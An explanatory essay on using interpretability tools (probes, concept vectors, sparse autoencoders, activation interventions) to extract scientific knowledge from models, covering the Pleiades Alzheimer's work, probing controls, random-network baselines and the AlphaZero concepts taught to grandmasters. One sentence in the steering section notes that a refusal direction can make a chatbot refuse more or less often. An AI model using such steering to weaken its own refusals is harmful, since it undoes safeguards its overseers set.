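# Reading scientific knowledge out of AI models, and what it shows about what they represent

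## What it means to read knowledge out of a model

Neural networks are programs that learn from examples. Scientists use them to predict the shapes of proteins, next week's weather and which patients have a disease, and some of these networks now do better than any person. A network stores what it has learned in millions or billions of numbers that no human chose. Interpretability researchers study those numbers, and some aim to recover new scientific knowledge about proteins, genomes or planets in a form that people can state and test.

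The company Prima Mente, for instance, built Pleiades, a network whose output helps to detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. The interpretability company Goodfire then examined the network's internals to find out how. According to Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, the researchers expected the signal to lie in methylation, a chemical change to DNA that earlier work had linked to the disease. Instead, the length of the fragments mattered more, which nobody had systematically studied in Alzheimer's before. Goodfire leaves open whether this finding about Pleiades also holds for the disease itself or only reflects how the laboratory collected its samples.

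### Activations and the tools for reading them

A network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights (numbers that training adjusts) and passes a new list to the next layer. The numbers a layer computes for an input are called its activations, or the network's internal representation of that input. When an image classifier processes a photograph of a zebra, a middle layer might produce 2,000 numbers, which later layers use to compute a score for "zebra". Those 2,000 numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space called activation space, so we can talk about directions in that space.

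A probe is a small model, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a known quantity from activations. If h is the list of activations, a linear probe computes w·h + b. The researcher fits w and b on some inputs and checks the predictions on others. Goodfire's probes accurately recovered a DNA fragment's length and methylation from the last layer of Pleiades, but they recovered its position in the genome less well.

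A concept vector is a direction in activation space along which a concept is more or less present. To get one for stripes, a researcher collects pictures with and without stripes, trains a linear classifier to separate their activations, and takes the direction from one group to the other. The researcher can then test whether moving in that direction changes the model's zebra score. The zebra example comes from AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022), which reports a keynote by Been Kim of Google DeepMind.

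Both tools need someone to name the concept beforehand, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a second network that learns a large dictionary of features and rewrites each of the model's activations as a sum of a few of them. People then look at which inputs switch each feature on. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) recount in *From Observation to Insight* that some features in ESM-2, a model of protein sequences, match binding sites, the places where a protein attaches to other molecules. However, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that a second SAE trained on the same activations may learn different individual features.

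An attribution scores how much each part of an input, or each feature, contributed to an output. For example, it might give each pixel in an image a number for how far that pixel pushed a classifier towards "bird". People easily read too much into these scores. Kim (2023), in *Alignment and Interpretability*, describes a proof that, for a widely used class of methods, a score of zero does not show that the network ignores the pixel.

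An intervention is more direct. The researcher removes, swaps or adds to an activation and observes the output. For example, they could subtract the stripes direction from the model's activations for a zebra image and see whether the zebra score drops.

Researchers who think they know what matters inside a large model may try distillation, which replaces it with a small, readable model built from what they found. Goodfire's small model had eleven inputs. They may also try symbolic regression, which searches for an algebraic expression that fits a set of numbers. Given the planets' distances from the Sun and the lengths of their years, it should find Kepler's law that the square of a planet's year is proportional to the cube of its distance.

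### Learning by prediction, and what experts may lack

Most of the networks discussed here learn by prediction. Prima Mente trained Pleiades on 1.9 trillion tokens, where a token is one DNA letter or a mark for a methyl group. For each stretch of sequence, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. A training algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Nobody labels the genes, but any regularity that improves the predictions can end up in the weights, whether or not biologists have a name for it. A foundation model is a large model that learns from broad data in this way and that people then adapt to many tasks. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program, instead learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game.

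If such a system outperforms the best experts, it seems to have something they lack. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) lists three things this might be: pure computational power, a new way of reasoning over existing knowledge, or knowledge that people do not yet have. People can't learn anything from computational power, which made early chess engines strong by letting them examine far more lines of play than a human could.

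Outside chess, the network may simply be exploiting a quirk of the test, such as a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on the images of its sicker patients. So superhuman accuracy is a reason to look inside the network, but little more. It isn't a requirement either, since a model may have something to teach merely because its strategies are unfamiliar, as Schut (2025) notes in *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*.

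### Five questions about a finding

A researcher who finds something that looks like knowledge inside a network has five questions to ask about it, and each needs its own evidence.

1. Is it encoded? A probe can recover it from the activations.
2. Does the model use it? Changing it inside the model changes the output.
3. Does it hold in new data? The relation survives among patients, places or days that played no part in training.
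4. Is it a cause in the world? Changing the thing itself, and leaving the model alone, changes the outcome.
5. Is it new to people? Experts did not have it already.

A yes to one question does not imply a yes to the next. Networks are flexible enough to encode many features by chance that play no part in their decisions, as Schut observes, and Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which language models encoded grammatical properties that their task did not need. A cue that the network does use may not hold outside the training data, and one that holds everywhere may still be a by-product of the real cause. A real cause may have been known for decades; the binding sites in ESM-2, for example, are well-established biology. The answer to the fifth question can also be yes while the fourth is still unanswered, as with the fragment lengths in Pleiades.

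### The storm and the barometer

Philosophers have long used the example of a barometer to distinguish prediction from causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) traces the example to a 1969 work by Richard Jeffrey. In a version of this example for AI models, a coastal weather station trains a small network to forecast storms from its logbook, which records the barometer reading, the temperature and the initials of the clerk on duty each morning.

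A probe recovers both the barometer reading and the clerk's initials from the activations, so the network encodes both. To test whether the network uses them, the researcher takes the activations from a calm day and replaces the part that carries the barometer reading with the same part from a day when the needle had dropped. The forecast changes to "storm". Swapping the initials also shifts the forecast, because one clerk happened to work most of the stormy mornings. The network therefore uses both. The next year that clerk retires and the initials no longer help predict storms, but the barometer reading predicts them as well as before.

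Yet nobody can stop a storm by pushing the needle back up. Write A for a drop in air pressure, B for a falling needle and S for a storm. B and S occur together more often than chance would have it:

p(B and S) > p(B) × p(S)

The reason is that A brings about both. For anyone who already knows what the pressure did, the needle adds nothing:

p(S | A and B) = p(S | A)

The same equality holds on days without a pressure drop. Philosophers say that A screens B off from S. If the pressure falls but the needle sticks, a storm is just as likely as it would be with a working instrument, though the network won't predict it.

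In an invented example, the pressure drops on 20% of days. The barometer's needle falls on 90% of those days and on 5% of the others. Storms follow on 60% of the days when the pressure drops and on 5% of the others. A storm therefore follows on half of the days when the needle falls and on about 6% of the rest, so the barometer predicts storms very well. If somebody instead set the needle each morning by tossing a coin, storms would follow on 16% of days whichever way it pointed.

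The coin matters because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains, an experimenter who first checks the real pressure and sets the dial to match will still see the correlation, even with no causal link behind it. The change must also affect the outcome only through the thing changed. Patients who take a useless drug, for example, may recover because of the placebo effect. Philosophers call a manipulation that meets such conditions an intervention, the same word that interpretability researchers use for changing an activation. Changing the activation alters the forecast, but so does moving the needle, which has no effect on the weather.

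The last test is novelty, which the barometer also fails because people have used it to predict the weather for centuries. Even if a network combined several instruments' readings into a good internal estimate of air pressure, and so represented the cause, a meteorologist would learn nothing new from it.

### What people know and what machines know

Kim's 2022 keynote illustrated the question of novelty with two overlapping circles, H for what people represent and M for what machines represent. The overlap, M∩H, is what both represent, H−M is what only people represent, and M−H is what only machines represent. Her example of M−H is move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Commentators found the move very strange, and it changed the course of the game. In her 2023 talk, Kim compared the gap between human and machine representations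 to the Korean word *jeong*, which means an affection that is less than love, never romantic and slow to grow. A foreigner can come to understand the word, but has to learn a good deal about Korea to do so.

Schut and colleagues complain that most interpretability work covers only the overlap between human and machine concepts. Probes are probably limited to this overlap, because someone has to supply them with a concept that people already have. Even within the overlap, the human and machine concepts may differ more than they seem to. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) discuss a single unit that OpenAI found in a language model and named the "sentiment neuron" because it tracked whether a text was positive or negative. They argue that the familiar name hides how the machine's version probably differs from the human one.

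How much of M−H people could ever learn is in dispute. Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap to widen as machines pass human ability. They contrast this with the view that scale will close the gap, which rests on how much the overlap has grown since language models could barely produce a coherent paragraph. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) raises the possibility of "alien concepts", which it defines as concepts that no effort or explanation could translate into human terms. It treats it as a conjecture that few of them matter to what networks do. So far, chess grandmasters have learned some of AlphaZero's ideas, but AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures at a superhuman level, had given people no new intuitions by the time of *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025).

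A more basic problem is that the picture has no circle for what is true of the world. Schut and colleagues use "representational space" and "knowledge" interchangeably, which does little harm in chess, where the result of the game shows whether an idea was good. In other fields, M−H will contain mistakes as well as discoveries. It would include the link between a clerk's initials and the weather, which the network has picked up but no meteorologist believes.

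### Studying the model and studying the world

Hu and colleagues distinguish research that studies how a network computes what it does from research that uses the network to learn about something else. In Schut's comparison, someone checking a model for deceptive behaviour needs an explanation that is faithful to what the model computes, while someone looking for signs of a disease needs one that matches the process that generated the data, and can tolerate some unfaithfulness to the model. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the safety problem of getting a model to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer, involves both aims.

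The term "world model" can mean either the process behind the data, with its states and rules, or a network's internal counterpart of that process. The two can differ. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) notes that a rule extracted from a network can be faithful to the network even when the network is wrong about the world.

*Foundational values for foundation models* (2026) suggests that if several independent models explain a disease in the same way, the explanation is more likely to reflect what causes the disease. Agreement helps rule out accidents of a single training run, but it doesn't protect against a misleading cue that all the data share. For example, ten networks trained on data from ten weather stations would all link a falling barometer to storms, even though the barometer doesn't cause them. Hu and colleagues instead ask for evidence from outside the interpretability analysis,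 such as experiments or new measurements, and treat a mechanism found in a network as a source of hypotheses until that evidence is available.

Posner and colleagues are more pessimistic. They write that interpretability research is about interpreting "the *model*, not the *world*". Ordinary training does not constrain how a network organises what it learns, so they doubt that anyone can simply extract real mechanisms afterwards. They may be right about many networks, but a finding can be useful even when the network relies on a by-product of the real mechanism. If a researcher discovered that the storm predictor depends on the barometer, and then asked what moves the barometer's needle, they would find air pressure.

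## Testing whether a model uses what it encodes

Finding the barometer reading in a storm predictor's activations does not show that the predictor depends on it. According to Hu and colleagues, researchers in earlier studies of language models tended to stop once a probe had recovered a quantity, without showing that the model used it. Some of those probe scores turned out to be weak evidence even of what the model encoded.

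### What a probe's score measures

To choose among several labels, such as noun, verb and adjective, a linear probe computes a score of the form w·h + b for each label and converts the scores into probabilities:

p(label | h) = softmax(Ah + b)

Here h is the activation for one word, A has a row of weights for each label, and b has a constant for each label. Softmax turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The researcher fits A and b without changing the network. Researchers can use the same formula with other labels to look for the state of the board in a network that plays Othello.

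In the late 2010s many researchers used probes to study ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe on its first layer could name the part of speech of 97.2% of words, choosing from 45 tags. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, wanted to know how much of this came from ELMo and how much from the probe. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "cat", for example, might count as tag 17 in every sentence. No rule of grammar predicts these tags, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang called this a control task and compared the two scores:

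selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Same network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger neural probe is a tenth of a point more accurate than the linear one on the real tags, but it can also memorise almost any tags, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. The choice of measure can also reverse a conclusion. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probes were more accurate on the first layer because it makes individual words easier to identify.

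That suggestion also points to a weakness in the control. The tags are random, but they depend on the word, which the activations encode. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that prompts the language model itself for the answer. It scored 74.48% on random tags, 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested otherwise. So low selectivity doesn't show whether the knowledge is in the probe or in the model.

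Researchers still use control probes, and now tend to design them around the specific shortcut they are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying in an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by telling early states from late ones. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

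### Untrained networks as a baseline

A high score can also come from the input. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran the standard analysis of the time. In the results, activity in parts of the salmon's brain predicted the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests, and some matched by chance.

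*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with BERT, another early language model, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. A probe on this untrained network still predicted whether a film review was positive or negative better than chance. The random network had learned nothing about reviews, but different words still produced different activations, and the probe could use those differences.

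The paper's remedy is to run the same analysis on B random networks and count how many do at least as well as the trained one:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With B = 100, the smallest possible p is about 0.01. On film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. On parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from them. The third experiment used the small language model Pythia-160M to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Here the random networks kept the trained model's embeddings, the numbers it assigns to each token before any further computation. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer, while trained layers improved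 on it slightly. The trained layers therefore add some information about geography, but most of their score can be achieved with the embeddings alone.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) seemed less exposed to this problem because nobody supplies them with labels. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of the same models with randomised weights. For 100 features from each SAE, a language model described the text that activated the feature, then tried to use the description to recognise where the feature was active. In the larger models, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones. Scores fell to about chance when Heap and colleagues fed a trained model fresh noise in place of each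 word, which shows that features can fail the test.

The features did differ in kind. In the random networks, they mostly responded to single words, such as "trainers" or "papers". Deeper layers of the trained models had features that responded to a range of words and could still be described accurately. Heap and colleagues conclude that a good average score doesn't show that SAEs have found anything in a trained model, but not that SAEs find nothing there. They also mention earlier work on chess, in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Language may be unusually easy for a random network because single words already carry so much meaning. Researchers have to check for each kind of data, such as proteins or genomes, whether it behaves more like language or chess.

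Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. They packed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some far rarer than others. Four SAE designs each reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. This makes SAEs less useful for discovery, since biologists have probably already noticed the common patterns.

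### Encoded but unused

Even a probe that passes all these controls may recover a quantity that the model never computes. For example, a video game might store the horizontal positions of two characters, x₁ and x₂, in memory. A linear probe with weights 1 and −1 recovers the distance x₁ − x₂ perfectly, even if the program never subtracts one from the other. The distance is in memory only in the sense that someone could work it out from the stored positions.

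The same could happen in a model of DNA. Species that separated long ago have less similar DNA. If a model gives similar sequences similar activations, a probe can recover how far apart two species are on the evolutionary tree, whether or not the model uses that information.

Some researchers reply that the quantity often traces out a compact shape in a few dimensions of activation space, which is some evidence that the model uses it. But this evidence is weak when the same shape would appear whether or not the model used the quantity. For example, even a random projection of the activations onto a few dimensions might preserve the distances between species.

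A successful probe is weak evidence that a network uses a quantity. For example, suppose a researcher starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the network uses it. If probes succeed for 95% of the quantities that networks use and 80% of those they don't, a success raises that probability to just 54%. If only 10% of unused quantities passed the test, and 95% of used ones still did, a success would raise it to 90%. To get a test like that, researchers usually have to change the activations and see what happens to the output.

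### Removing, swapping and adding

Let v be a direction in activation space with length 1, such as the direction along which the barometer reading varies. To remove it, the researcher subtracts the part of the activation that lies along v:

h′ = h − (v·h)v

If the forecasts change, the network depended on something in that direction, but not necessarily the barometer reading. Other information may lie along the same direction, and the rest of the network now receives an activation that may never have occurred in training. Hu and colleagues give a parallel from neuroscience. Briefly silencing a particular brain region in zebra finches immediately impairs their singing, but birds with permanent damage to that region recover. The sudden silencing had disrupted regions downstream.

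If the forecasts don't change, the network may still use the reading, because other parts of a network can make up for a missing one. Researchers call this self-repair or the "hydra effect". In language models, how much the other parts compensate varies from input to input.

The swap from the barometer example changes only the part along v. With x as the calm day and x₂ as the day when the needle dropped, the new activation is:

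h′ = h(x) + (v·h(x₂) − v·h(x))v

A swap is more informative than a removal because the value along v is now one that the network really produces, and the researcher can predict how the forecast should change. But the combination of one day's barometer with everything else from another day may still be unnatural. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) recount a dispute about this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. Critics of one swapping method showed that it can activate pathways that are inactive in normal use, which gives a false picture of how the network works. Its defenders answered that the resulting explanation can still be used to predict and control the network's behaviour. That answer will satisfy an engineer who wants to control the model, but it is less useful to a biologist who wants to know what the model relies on when nobody is interfering with it.

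Steering adds a direction instead. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the usual recipe, which takes the average activation in examples of a behaviour, subtracts the average in examples without it, and adds a multiple of the difference:

v = mean(h | behaviour) − mean(h | no behaviour)

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the push, and v is not rescaled after the subtraction. If the direction is built from requests that a chatbot refuses and requests that it answers, steering can make the chatbot refuse more or less often. Researchers have used the same idea to amplify chess concepts in AlphaZero. Success shows that the direction can influence the output, but Barez and colleagues warn that the push may affect several features at once or work through an unintended route, and that a direction that works on one set of inputs may fail on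 another.

Intervention scores need baselines too. One standard test edits a language model's activations so that it places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. Korznikov and colleagues ran this test with ordinary SAEs and with SAEs whose features had to stay close to random starting directions. The restricted SAEs scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72. This near tie understates the value of training, because the restriction still allowed up to 36% of a direction's squared length to come from training. When they froze the directions completely, the score dropped to about 0.6. Training the directions therefore helps, but a large dictionary of random directions achieves most of the score without it.

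### Several explanations for one network

More than one explanation of a model may score perfectly on every intervention tried. Méloux and colleagues trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, meaning every subset of its neurons and connections that leads from the inputs to the output. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. A reading of a circuit assigns a logical operation to each neuron, and each circuit had 536 consistent readings on average, for a total of about 45,500 explanations.

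They also worked in the other direction, starting with two possible algorithms for XOR and looking for parts of the network that matched each algorithm's steps. A match counted only if every swap changed the network's output exactly as it changed the algorithm's. They found 159 perfect matches, some for each algorithm. Statisticians call a problem like this non-identifiable because the evidence fits more than one answer.

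As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. These are toy networks, and nobody can list every circuit in a large model. But when Méloux and colleagues trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

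A simple example adapted from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows how conflicting explanations can pass the same test. A storm predictor has two internal units, A and B. Both equal 1 when the barometer's needle has fallen and 0 otherwise, and the network forecasts a storm if either is 1. The needle falls on 22 of 100 mornings, so the network forecasts 22 storms. One researcher says the network works through A, another says B, and a third says both. To test the first claim, they set B to 0, and the network still makes the same 22 forecasts. The other two claims also pass this test. A preference for simple explanations makes matters worse, since it favours A alone or B alone over the correct answer, which is both.

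The researchers can settle this with a different experiment, in which they set A to 1 every morning. The network then forecasts 100 storms, while someone who believes that only B matters expects 22 and is wrong on 78 mornings. Setting B to 1 every morning likewise rules out the view that only A matters. In this example the researchers know which experiment to run, but in a large network, finding the right one is most of the difficulty.

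Méloux and colleagues ask whether it matters that a network can have rival explanations. Physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Rival explanations of a network are harmless in the same way if they agree about everything a scientist might test. But if a protein model relies on a binding site according to one explanation and on the protein's length according to another, the two lead to different experiments, and the scientist needs to know that both are still possible.

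### A logic of inference

Hu and colleagues have proposed rules for inferring mechanisms from observations like these. They drew the rules largely from neuroscience, where the same problems arise in studying brains. The storm predictor can illustrate the rules if we add a third unit, C, which records which clerk is on duty but has no connection to the forecast.

The result depends on the method of measurement. A researcher who removes one unit at a time sees 22 storm forecasts whichever unit is missing, and might decide that none of the units matters. Setting one unit at a time to 1 instead produces 100 storm forecasts for unit A or B and 22 for unit C.

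Hu and colleagues also want researchers to treat the choice of what to study as a hypothesis. A and B each look unimportant when removed alone, but removing both leaves no storm forecasts, so the pair explains more than either unit does. Researchers also have to distinguish information that is present from information the network uses. A probe on C names the clerk correctly on all 100 mornings, yet changing C alters none of the forecasts.

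Once a researcher knows that a unit matters, they still have to find out what it does. A might track the needle or the cold weather that often comes with a falling needle. To find out which, the researcher edits the temperature in the logbook for all 100 mornings, and A never changes. When they reverse the needle entries instead, A changes every time. The researcher can also test whether the units depend on each other. B could get its value from A, or both could respond to the needle separately. If the researcher removes A and B still equals 1 on the same 22 mornings, they are separate. Neuroscientists ran a similar test on mice that were preparing a movement. When they briefly silenced the planning area on one side of the brain, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced both sides, it did not recover before it was time to move.

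The last rule is to look for what stays the same across retraining. If the researcher retrains the storm predictor from ten random starting points, some networks might have one copy of the needle reading and others three, while all ten still forecast a storm when the needle falls. The claim about the needle would then be safer than any claim about unit A. Hu and colleagues cite a similar result for SAEs, in which the broader regions of activation space that the features occupy are reproducible even when retraining changes the individual features.

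These rules are sensible, but they are much easier to follow in a network with three units, which form only three pairs. One dictionary that Korznikov and colleagues trained had 73,728 features. Those form about 2.7 billion pairs, and in any pair one feature might be a backup for the other.

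## Concept vectors from AlphaZero, taught to chess grandmasters

Chess is one of the few subjects in which researchers have tried to extract an idea from a network's activations and teach it to people. Centuries of books and recorded games document much of what people already know about chess. AlphaZero plays far better than anyone alive, and it learned without human games.

### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

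AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. Given a position, the network computes a probability for each possible move and a forecast of the game's result. The search procedure uses the network to explore possible continuations before AlphaZero moves. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, studied the network without the search. They collected concepts that programmers had already written as formulas, such as king safety and piece mobility. Many came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine. They trained linear probes to predict each concept from each layer of the network, at many points in its training.

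The probes mostly did badly on the raw position and on the untrained network, which rules out the simplest false positives. Many concepts became much easier to recover after about 32,000 of the million training steps, and accuracy usually levelled off by the tenth of the network's 20 layers. McGrath and colleagues also predicted AlphaZero's forecasts from the number of pieces on each side, and during training the weights for knights, bishops, rooks and queens settled close to the values people conventionally give them.

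The later layers were harder to explain. When McGrath and colleagues searched these layers' activations for patterns without using human labels, most of what they found had no obvious meaning. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for another network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers but only 50–65% in the deeper ones. The deeper layers may hold ideas that people lack, or they may just be converting an assessment of the position into a choice of move, which would also lower a probe's accuracy.

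### Finding a concept without naming it

Looking for ideas that people lack requires a method that doesn't start from a human label. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), the published version of their 2023 preprint, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues describe a method that starts from AlphaZero's decisions.

The researchers first searched AlphaZero's games for positions where two versions of the program disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo scale of playing strength, which means the stronger one would be expected to score about 61% against the weaker. AlphaZero acquired the stronger version's additional knowledge late in training, so that knowledge is less likely to be basic.

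For each position, AlphaZero's search produces a line of play that it rates best, along with many that it rates lower. Schut and colleagues assumed that the chosen line contains more of some concept than a rejected line does, such as more active pieces. (If the point of the plan is to prevent something, the chosen line contains less.) They ignored pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, because the choice between them could be arbitrary. The concept vector v is then the solution to an optimisation problem:

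minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |v_d|

such that v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the network's activation after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ is the activation after t moves of the rejected one. Minimising the sum of absolute values pushes most entries in v to zero, which keeps the concept compact. A vector of all zeros would also satisfy these inequalities, so a working version has to require a minimum gap between the two sides.

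For example, suppose activations have only two numbers and the required gap is 1. The chosen line's activation minus the rejected line's is (2, 1) after one move and (1, −0.5) after two. The first number is higher in the chosen line both times, but the second is higher only after the first move. The smallest vector that meets both conditions is (1, 0), which gives the second number no weight.

AlphaZero's activations are much larger. Schut and colleagues used two late layers with 16,384 numbers each, but a single pair of lines gives only a few inequalities. They added more inequalities by including rejected lines that split from the chosen one at later moves. A line 10 moves deep with five such branches would give at most about 50 inequalities, so many vectors could still satisfy them. Some of the vectors they found represented familiar concepts, and others fitted only the position they came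 from.

Schut and colleagues tested their method on concepts that people had already labelled. In one test, called amplification, they steered AlphaZero with a concept vector and checked whether its play changed as expected. Their preprint reports this test only for the human-labelled concepts, so the evidence that AlphaZero uses the newly discovered vectors is less direct. Those vectors separate the lines AlphaZero chose from the lines it rejected, but so would anything correlated with the real reason for the choice.

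### Filtering for teachability and novelty

Schut and colleagues next discarded vectors that carried no useful knowledge. They considered a concept useful if learning it helps another player, so they tested each one on a weaker version of AlphaZero.

The researchers searched for other positions in which the same vector separated the chosen line from a rejected one. They called these positions prototypes and split them at random into a training set and a test set. For the student, they took versions of AlphaZero saved earlier in training and used the latest one that agreed with the finished program's first choice on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained the student to match the finished program's move probabilities on the training set, then measured how often the two agreed on the test set.

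Learning from the stronger program's moves might improve a weaker program regardless of which positions are used, so other students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games for comparison. Students trained on prototypes learned the concept faster. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they played these positions as well as versions of AlphaZero that had gone through 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. This stage, including the requirement that the student initially agree with the stronger program's moves less than 20% of the time, removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

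The second filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's games through AlphaZero's network, and found the main directions in which each set of activations varied. They then tried to rebuild every concept vector from k human directions and from k AlphaZero directions:

novelty(k) = error with k human directions − error with k AlphaZero directions

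The error is the squared distance between the vector and the closest match those directions can produce. Suppose the vector is (0, 1), the main human direction is (1, 0) and the main AlphaZero direction is (0.6, 0.8). The human direction can't reproduce any of the vector, so its error is 1. The closest match along the AlphaZero direction is (0.48, 0.64), which gives an error of 0.36. The novelty score is the difference, 0.64. A concept passed only if its score was positive for every k tested, which removed 27.1% of those left by the first filter. Of every 10,000 candidates, about 240 would survive the first filter and 175 the second.

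### The grandmaster study

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each worked on a different set of three or four concepts. In the first phase, they tried to find the best move in four puzzles per concept. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with the continuations AlphaZero had calculated. In the third, they tried four new puzzles per concept. The researchers did not tell the players which puzzles belonged together or describe the concepts in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

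| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | +22 |

Schut and colleagues report a gain of 6 points for the fourth player. That would fit a score of 7 out of 16 (44%), but the published count is 7 out of 15.

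In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero instead played the bishop to g5. Black attacks it by advancing a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3. The pawn on h6 leaves Black's king weaker, so a few moves later AlphaZero can give up its queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on h7.

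A second puzzle for the same concept begins with a quiet queen move that prepares to sacrifice a pawn in front of White's king. The grandmaster missed both ideas and solved none of the concept's four puzzles in the first phase. After studying AlphaZero's lines, the grandmaster solved two of the four new puzzles.

It is unclear exactly what this player learned. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactical threats against an opponent's weaknesses for long-term gains, often to improve the placement of one's own pieces. They acknowledge that this description may not capture the concept, and that it isn't obvious what the two puzzles have in common. They also graphed how the vector relates to named concepts and found links to controlling space and recapturing pieces. Those links fit the puzzles, but they would also fit much of ordinary chess.

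On two of the 13 concepts, the players found fewer of AlphaZero's moves after the lesson than before it, and on three their scores did not change. Schut and colleagues suggest that some puzzles were harder than others, that some concepts may be harder to teach, and that players may have overthought their answers.

Chance could also explain the failures. Suppose the lessons raised a player's chance of solving any puzzle from 25% to 47%, whatever the concept. With four puzzles for each concept before the lessons and four after, we would expect scores to rise on about eight of the 13 concepts, stay level on three and fall on two, which matches the actual results. The results therefore give no reason to think that the grandmasters learned some concepts and not others. They would look the same if the players had learned no particular concept but had become better at this kind of puzzle in general.

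### How much the players learned

The overall improvement of 22 points is uncertain because the study was small. Treating every puzzle as an independent test gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 40 points. But only four people attempted the puzzles, and each person's mood or style of play may have affected their results. Treating each player's change as a single observation gives an interval of about 1 to 45 points.

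Schut and colleagues instead calculate that players solved an average of 0.85 more puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The average matches the published counts, but the standard error doesn't. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, so if those counts are right, the standard error must be at least 0.32. Even at that minimum, the 95% interval runs from about 0.15 to 1.5 puzzles per concept. The improvement may well be real, but the published standard error makes it look much more certain than it is.

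Even if the improvement was real, it might not have come from the concepts. The study had no control group, so nobody knows how much the players would have improved after seeing AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions. By the third phase, each player had seen a dozen or more solutions, many surprising, and may just have learned to look for odd, quiet moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but argue that elite players already search for such moves, so seeing examples should influence them less.

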